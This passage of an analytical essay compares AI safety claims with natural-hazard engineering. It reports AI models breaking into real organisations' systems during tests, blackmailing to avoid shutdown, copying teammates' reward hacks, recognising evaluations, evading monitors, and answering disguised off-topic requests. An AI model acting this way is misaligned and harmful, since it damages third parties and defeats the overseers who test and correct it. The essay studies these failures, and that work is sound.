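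If METR is right, the rating depends mostly on the first claim and will change as models improve. Suppose there is a 5% chance of severe hidden misalignment, a 2% chance that such a model could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 30% chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these invented figures gives a risk of 0.03%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to carry out the plan and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 0.75%, 25 times as high.

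The multiplication also assumes the three chances are independent, but one property of a model could raise all of them. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them could hide its abilities, appear aligned and perhaps avoid the monitors too. That would be a common-cause failure affecting the first, third and fifth claims. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its list of limitations, which says models may recognise tests more often and have stronger covert abilities than it believes. It also warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which would be a cliff-edge effect.

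The claims about safeguards look weaker than the public evidence alone would suggest, because examples that Anthropic left out of the public version lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists the lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including one in which unmonitored agents ran without restrictions and with access to sensitive resources. The fifth and sixth claims therefore depend on whether the monitoring is running as well as on how well it works.

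METR's agreement is limited evidence too. Jurkovic and colleagues say their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging the company's argument rather than testing its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a broader pilot, assessed misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

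The seventh claim, that the threat models are sufficient, is the closest to a claim about a design basis. In its February report, Anthropic said it concentrated on a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks. In August it still did not treat hacking by its models as a separate threat model, even though the break-ins had led it to raise its misalignment rating. A hazard missing from the list of threat models can therefore still affect an assessment, but only after somebody has noticed it.

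## What happens when AI systems operate outside tested conditions?

Developers mostly test an AI model in a sealed environment, where it works alone on tasks they have chosen, and then rely on the results holding elsewhere. Experiments and accidents in 2025 and 2026 showed several ways the results may not hold, although some models behaved just as well in unfamiliar conditions.

Some models have failed in conditions nobody had thought of. In other cases, developers knew about the condition but left it out of their tests or told the model to avoid it. A model can also fail in conditions its developer has said it can handle, as most of the Texas power plants that froze in 2021 did.

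### Cybersecurity tests that reached the real internet

In four cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' computers. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machines. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment had left a connection open without either company knowing. The instructions also did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise.

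Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The company found a fourth in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

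| Model | What it did | What its written reasoning said about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into a third party's systems, then stopped | It was in a replica of the whole internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and deleted user records at a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | The company was real but part of the exercise |
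| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's machine and read personal information | The machine was part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because it had told the models they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, concluding that the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

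To test this, investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies labelled 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified output as real in only three cases, or about 1%. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies did not see the earlier context, including the instruction that there was no internet access. Some of the gap could reflect reasonable trust in that instruction.

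In a second experiment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at roughly 45%. Telling the model outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, although in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

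Reminders of the task's limits also wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so further evidence of that made no difference. The model rarely checked whether any limits applied, but a notice on the target's system forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it touched the system from 69% to 23%, and a direct note in the instructions cut the share to zero.

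The internal research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic at first found reassuring. But in reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. When the instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up eight times, but the command did not work.

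### What Anthropic had and had not considered

Nobody had considered the combination of conditions behind these incidents. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its permitted limits. It had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, but its pre-release audits gave no warning of anything this severe.

By contrast, Anthropic deliberately ran the tests without its usual filters to measure everything the models could do. Testing without filters is safe only if the environment is sealed. Anthropic later found that the filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

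Anthropic had also rejected some training that might have helped. It trained one version of Mythos 5 on impossible exercises that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Staff found a version trained without the exercises much more usable, and weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy, so Anthropic released the version without them. It now calls that decision a mistake.

Better isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but not the one described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Britain's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

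One safeguard would have failed together with the model. An Anthropic monitor reads transcripts afterwards for signs of sabotage and recklessness. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The model's mistaken reasoning was a common cause that could disable both the model's restraint and the check on it.

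Newer models did better in simulated versions of these situations. In a capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In other coding tasks that gave models a reason to break out of their test environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. None of eight production models repeated the attack on Hugging Face in a simplified simulation, but a variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

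### Teams that act less safely than one agent

Most alignment tests involve one model working for one user, but companies increasingly run several agents as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements, using the same Claude model for every member of a team. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

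The instructions required a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both requirements. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even a perfect choice of those 27 would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide whether to put patients or costs first.

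In the team version, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. A second task, organized the same way, was to recommend news articles while limiting both misinformation and the loss of readers. The table shows how far the team's average safety score fell below a single agent's, over about 30 runs of each.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
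|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

For Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the difference on the sepsis task was 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28, but it had the smallest difference on the news task. A developer who knew how a single agent behaved, and even how a team behaved on one task, could not have predicted how the team would behave on the other.

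Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4.

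In that analysis, another Claude model labelled the behaviour in each transcript and had access to the number of patients the program had missed, which could have made it more likely to find lapses in bad runs, although the researchers required it to quote evidence. Changing who was responsible provided a better test. On the sepsis task, making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, and having the manager write a safety specification, brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent. Reviews by other agents did not, and a group chat helped only some models. On the news task, the link to responsibility was clear only for Opus 4.7.

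Developers already offer teams of agents as a normal way to use their models, so this condition is within the declared limits. They also knew it might matter, because an earlier study by some of the same researchers had found similar gaps. But the developers' alignment tests had focused on single agents, and in September Anthropic was still adapting its audits to include teams.

### Cheating that spreads

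Teammates can also make an agent break a rule it would follow alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

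Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this initial rise to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated.

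Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A company might give four agents the same task so that they can check one another. If each cheated 7% of the time independently, all four would cheat about once in 40,000 tasks. But if one had already cheated successfully and each of the others copied it 94% of the time, all four would cheat about 83% of the time (0.94³).

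Rejecting the cheat helped but did not stop agents from cheating. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Agents may copy a recorded cheat partly because its acceptance implies permission and partly because the record contains working code that passes the test. After a rejection, they no longer have that permission but can still see the code.

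Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

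Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. With 84 cases, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. Vaid also mentions a study with a different set-up, in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of companies may not hold in other set-ups.

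Every agent had instructions not to cheat, so these failures happened inside the declared limits. In ordinary tests, agents do not see other agents' graded work.

### Requests outside the assigned role

Companies often give a general model a narrow job, such as scheduling hospital appointments, and instruct it to refuse everything else. The instruction works like a small operational design domain. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models with downloadable weights could follow such instructions.

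The researchers wrote instructions for 21 such assistants, each with a list of allowed and forbidden topics. They asked every assistant 50 questions that it should answer and 3,351 general-knowledge questions that it should refuse. They then had another model rewrite the forbidden questions to look as if they belonged to the assistant's job, without changing their content. These are some of the results in English.

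| Model | Answered permitted questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 99.9% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99% | 80% | 36% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 74% | 94% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 70% | 4% |

Qwen-3 looks almost perfect on plain questions, but disguised off-topic questions got past it about 70% of the time. Mistral resisted best, partly because it refused so many questions, including more than a quarter of those it should have answered. The paper's text gives the miss rates for three of the larger models, Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.3, as 12% for plain off-topic questions and 71% for disguised ones. The second figure should be 83%, as the paper's table shows, because 71 is the increase in percentage points.

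In these tests the designers had anticipated the condition and explicitly excluded it, but the models answered anyway. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a harmless forbidden question has lost control and might also fail when more is at stake. That is plausible but unproven, since a model that has learned to be helpful might answer a maths question and still refuse to reveal a patient's records. Prompts that pointed Llama-3.3 back to its assigned role raised its refusals by 41 points, much as a recent reminder made Mythos 5 more likely to stop.

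The models in this study date from 2025, and a newer test of a related skill gave a much better result. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Because the evaluation tests hacking rather than off-topic questions, it does not show that newer models would resist disguised requests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also added a caution to it that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

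### Training on cases like the test

If a model fails a safety test, its developer can train it on similar cases until it passes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that this can improve the score without making the model much safer elsewhere. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude 4 models had sometimes chosen blackmail to avoid being shut down.

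The researchers think the original failure came from a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model only had to reply to a user. That had been enough for chatbots, but the dilemmas gave the model tools such as email. Developers had assumed that good behaviour in conversation would carry over to tool use.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. This cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its values cut the rate to about 3%, and using a larger set of these examples cut it to about 1%.

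The researchers then tried training on a different kind of conversation, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This achieved the same improvement on the test with about 3 million tokens (word fragments), compared with 85 million for the test-like examples. It also did better on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour, where training on the test-like examples had not reduced misalignment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, misbehaviour on the dilemmas was 19%.

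Training on documents about those principles, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, also improved behavior in situations the training did not cover. In one experiment, it reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later training in which the model learned from rewards.

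A second problem with training directly on the test is that the test stops working as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The blackmail score alone would not have revealed this difference. These failures were within the declared limits, since Anthropic wants Claude to behave well everywhere.

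Better training does not guarantee good behaviour in every new situation either. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. That would include Opus 4.7, which still attacked a real company when its exercise went wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these experiments rely on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use, which is weaker if the model can tell the difference. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested, and that it told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about it.

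By late 2026, developers routinely measured signs that a model knew it was being evaluated. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how a model's work will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

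Suppose a model recognises half of its tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. If its successor recognises 80% of the tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 2%, although nothing has changed for real users.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where their output had correctly described the environment as fake, so their rates of 31% and 33% may overstate what they would do on the real internet. The rates may also understate it if a model can reason its way to the false conclusion that a real system is fake, as Mythos 5 apparently did. A developer who does not know which effect is larger cannot tell whether to correct the test result up or down.

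A model's written reasoning does not show every time it recognises a test, because models do not write down everything that influences them. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity during the incident, it found weak signs of doubt that the model had not expressed. In 19% of the actions where the model called its environment simulated, a tool that translates internal activity into words indicated that the environment was real. The tool can produce made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

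Safety claims are about real use, so real use lies within their declared limits by definition, and developers have considered it at length. But no test can fully reproduce the conditions of real use, because it is still a test. Developers can make tests more realistic. In one section of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour by simulating its own staff's use of its coding agent. Anthropic says that realism is hard to achieve, partly because language models play the people in its simulations and sound like language models. Anthropic's four incidents took place on real systems, which makes them unusually valuable evidence. But the seven runs came to light because they went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a model would do the same.

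## How far does the comparison with natural hazards hold for AI?

The comparison of AI with Fukushima and Texas is an argument by analogy, and it is easier to judge once its premises are written out:

1. A safety claim holds only under the conditions that its authors assumed.
2. The people who choose those conditions are under pressure to save money or time.
3. Tests under those conditions cannot reveal how the system fails outside them.
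4. One condition that nobody assumed can defeat several safeguards together.

If all four premises are true of AI, a good test record gives little reassurance about new conditions, and developers need some protection that works whatever has gone wrong. But some of the premises are stronger than others, and AI differs from the sea and the weather in ways they don't cover.

### Testing the premises

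A claim that a model cannot do something depends on how hard the testers tried to make it do so. If a model is unable to help anyone make a pathogen, it is safe in that respect whoever uses it. But testers see only what the model did with the prompts and tools they gave it, and someone may later get more out of the same model with better prompts or further training. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a test result is therefore a lower bound on ability, which companies tend to treat as an upper bound.

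Fukushima was under cost pressure. TEPCO dug away a bluff there largely to save on pumping. In AI the pressure comes mostly from competition. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic deleted a promise that it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning think companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. The argument holds as long as people choose the conditions and can choose wrongly. Cost pressure helps to explain why their mistakes so often leave too little protection rather than too much.

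The premise about tests is too strong. An engineer who knows that a wall holds back 4 metres of water can calculate the load at 5 metres, because the physics is the same. AI developers have no such theory, and Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, observe that nobody understands well how a model carries its training over to unfamiliar situations. Sometimes the training carries over reliably, as when training on ethical advice improved Claude models' behaviour in quite different dilemmas. A test under familiar conditions is therefore some evidence of how a model will behave under unfamiliar ones, but it is hard to say how much for a given model.

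Individual cases support the last premise well. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, the model's mistaken reasoning also misled the monitor. But these cases don't establish how common such joint failures are.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1³) if their failures are independent. If the failures are fully correlated, all three fail together 10% of the time, so the second and third safeguards add nothing.

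Even a small shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose one condition arises 1% of the time and defeats all three safeguards, and their other failures are independent. The chance that all three fail together is then about 1.1%, compared with about 0.1% if they were fully independent. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the chance only to about 1.0%.

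Dung and Mai looked for such shared causes in seven alignment techniques, which are ways of building or training a model so that it does what people intend. They considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for it, in money or in performance.
- Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour.
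- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- The model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 |
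| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue, and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |
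| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven failure conditions. They also take the least time and money to add to current models, so a company short of either will tend to combine safeguards that fail together. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only dangerous generalisation threatens both. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI. It is also the closest of the seven to an event beyond the design basis, because the model is operating outside the situations it was trained on.

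The counts come from reasoning rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Two techniques can share a weakness without always failing at the same time, and nobody knows how often each condition arises. Some entries are also debatable. The table marks iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and safety testing, where a developer would most hope to find independent protection, so the overlap among training methods may be larger than the overlap across all of a company's safeguards.

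### Where the comparison breaks down

Tsunamis leave layers of sand, and the weather records that ERCOT uses go back to 1899. Analysts can estimate a return period from such evidence, even if the estimate is poor. They can't do the same for a new AI ability, because it has no earlier occurrences to count.

The formula for return periods also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. Suppose instead that a developer releases a model every three months, that the first has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident before it is replaced, and that each new model doubles the chance. Over two years the total risk is about 23%, compared with 0.8% if the chance stayed at 0.1%. Yet even with the doubling, there is a 98.5% chance of no accident in the first year, so a year without one would barely help anyone tell the two cases apart. These figures are invented, but Cotra thinks it is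 hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months, because AI may start to speed up its own development. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter most for that speed-up are becoming harder to measure.

Unlike natural hazards, people who want to misuse a model look for weak points in its safeguards. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests at random, someone who can try 500 different wordings has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one through. Banning accounts that keep trying helps, but protection that would be excellent against chance events can still be nearly worthless against a persistent attacker.

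Unlike an earthquake, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. During a British government evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Nuclear safety has a human version of this problem, since Chubu Electric's staff chose their earthquake simulations to satisfy a reviewer.

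AI systems also change faster than nuclear plants, so a safety argument for them can be out of date before anyone has finished checking it. The NRA spent nine years reviewing the shaking figure for Hamaoka, and the reactors were the same when it finished. When METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report appeared, newer models were already in use.

Fast development also makes corrections faster. After METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, Anthropic planned changes to the public version. By May, METR had published an updated review that anticipated those changes. TEPCO, by comparison, planned to finish its overdue tsunami assessments by 2016.

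The clearest advantage for AI is that developers can easily repeat tests. Nobody can repeat the 2011 tsunami with the reactor's generators moved uphill, but Anthropic could rerun its models from the moment before they attacked a real system, changing one detail at a time. It could also search old records. In its largest search, an automated first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then read those.

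Even searches that are easy to run depend on someone's assumptions about where to look. Anthropic's earlier search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and staff noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR. In the larger search, a Claude model judged the conduct of other Claude models, so the judge and the models it reviewed could share a weakness.

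### What nuclear analogies are good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into four areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Many of the works concern weapons, arms races and treaties. Those on domestic regulation, which are fairly recent, come closest to a comparison with Fukushima. One of their proposals is that developers, like nuclear operators, should have to show that risks stay below thresholds set in advance.

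Critics of these analogies object that AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies build it, and people disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even when the analogy fails, people can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

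By that standard, the comparison with natural hazards is useful mainly for its concepts. Common-cause failure, for example, happens to AI safeguards whether or not a model resembles a reactor. The comparison is much less useful for estimating how likely a disaster is. Hatz relays a warning that nuclear history is a single case. Another problem is that people study Fukushima and Texas because they failed, while three other nuclear plants on the same coast as Fukushima Daiichi survived the same tsunami.

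### The risks that nobody has listed

Collman and colleagues wrote their essay for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, though the views in the series are only those of its authors. They reviewed five safety frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from 2023 to early 2025. They complain that the frameworks list foreseeable dangers and then treat the list as nearly complete.

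A proper framework, in their view, would separately estimate the chances of failing to anticipate a dangerous ability, to detect it and to protect against it. It would then state how much risk remains and how much the company accepts. If those chances were 5%, 10% and 20%, each might sound tolerable, but the chance of at least one step failing would be about 32% (1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8).

Two of the examples given by Collman and colleagues closely resemble the tsunami case. Anthropic said that it did not understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments, and Japan's civil engineers had similarly left out the part of the trench off Fukushima. OpenAI promised new tests whenever a model's effective computing power had more than doubled. Collman and colleagues ask how the company could know that a smaller increase would never produce a sudden jump, or cliff-edge effect.

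Some of this is out of date. Anthropic now rates its overall misalignment risk as "low" and defends its list of threats, but it does not say what probability "low" stands for.

Demanding a number would not solve the problem by itself. TEPCO's analysts produced one for tsunamis in 2006, and it was almost certainly far too low. Still, outsiders can challenge a published figure and its assumptions more easily than they can challenge a verbal description of the risk.

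The best reply to this way of thinking is Kapoor and Narayanan's (2026) *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which rejects the assumption that agents acting outside human control would bring an endless list of dangers. They argue that society should identify particular risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each. They also expect warnings like the incidents of 2026, in which agents misbehaved publicly while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from able to cause serious harm. The public reacted fiercely to those incidents.

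This is a good reason to doubt that the first sign of trouble must be a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that warnings will always come in time, because the known incidents would not include any that an agent successfully hid. Warnings also help only if people act on them, and Texas left winter protection voluntary after warnings in both 1989 and 2011. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

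### Protection that does not depend on the cause

Under the FLEX strategy, American nuclear plants prepare for the loss of power and cooling, whatever the cause. The comparable approach for AI is to protect people's ability to limit what a system can reach and to stop it. This should help whether a model has bad aims, follows a malicious user or wrongly believes it is in a simulation.

The most practical candidate is containment: blocked network connections, narrow permissions, and an off switch the model cannot alter. Kapoor and Narayanan call such methods "AI control" and think extra money would do more good there than in alignment. They say known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents tried to find out how a test was grading them. This claim is counterfactual but plausible, since the agents needed internet access.

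Real incidents also show how containment fails. In Anthropic's four cases, the isolation had already failed before the model did anything, and the company's biological-weapons filters did not run on 133 million contractor chats. A second barrier helps only if the same mistake cannot disable it. AI developers could check this by copying Europe's nuclear stress tests, assuming that each barrier has failed in turn and seeing which protections still work.

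Other proposals have less evidence behind them. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) recommends strategies that do not require probability estimates, including fail-safe design and firebreaks, which keep a failure from spreading. These strategies still depend on what the designer imagined. At Fukushima's Unit 1, for example, a fail-safe circuit shut off cooling.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws a different lesson from nuclear history. It proposes building human values into a model's training from the start, just as engineers after Chernobyl looked for reactors that were safe by design instead of adding safety devices to dangerous ones. Anthropic's success with training on principles and stories gives the proposal some indirect support. But a model trained this way might still generalise badly, and then there would be no separate layer to catch the error.

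Dung and Mai suggest keeping alternative alignment methods in reserve. If models began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method designed to avoid that. This resembles keeping a spare generator on high ground. But a spare generator is ready to run, while most of the alternative methods have never produced a model as capable as the models that would be replaced.

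Containment therefore has the best evidence, but mainly against harm that requires access the model should not have. It does much less to prevent harm the model can cause with the access it is allowed. For example, a model assigned to write safety analyses could write a misleading one without any extra permission.
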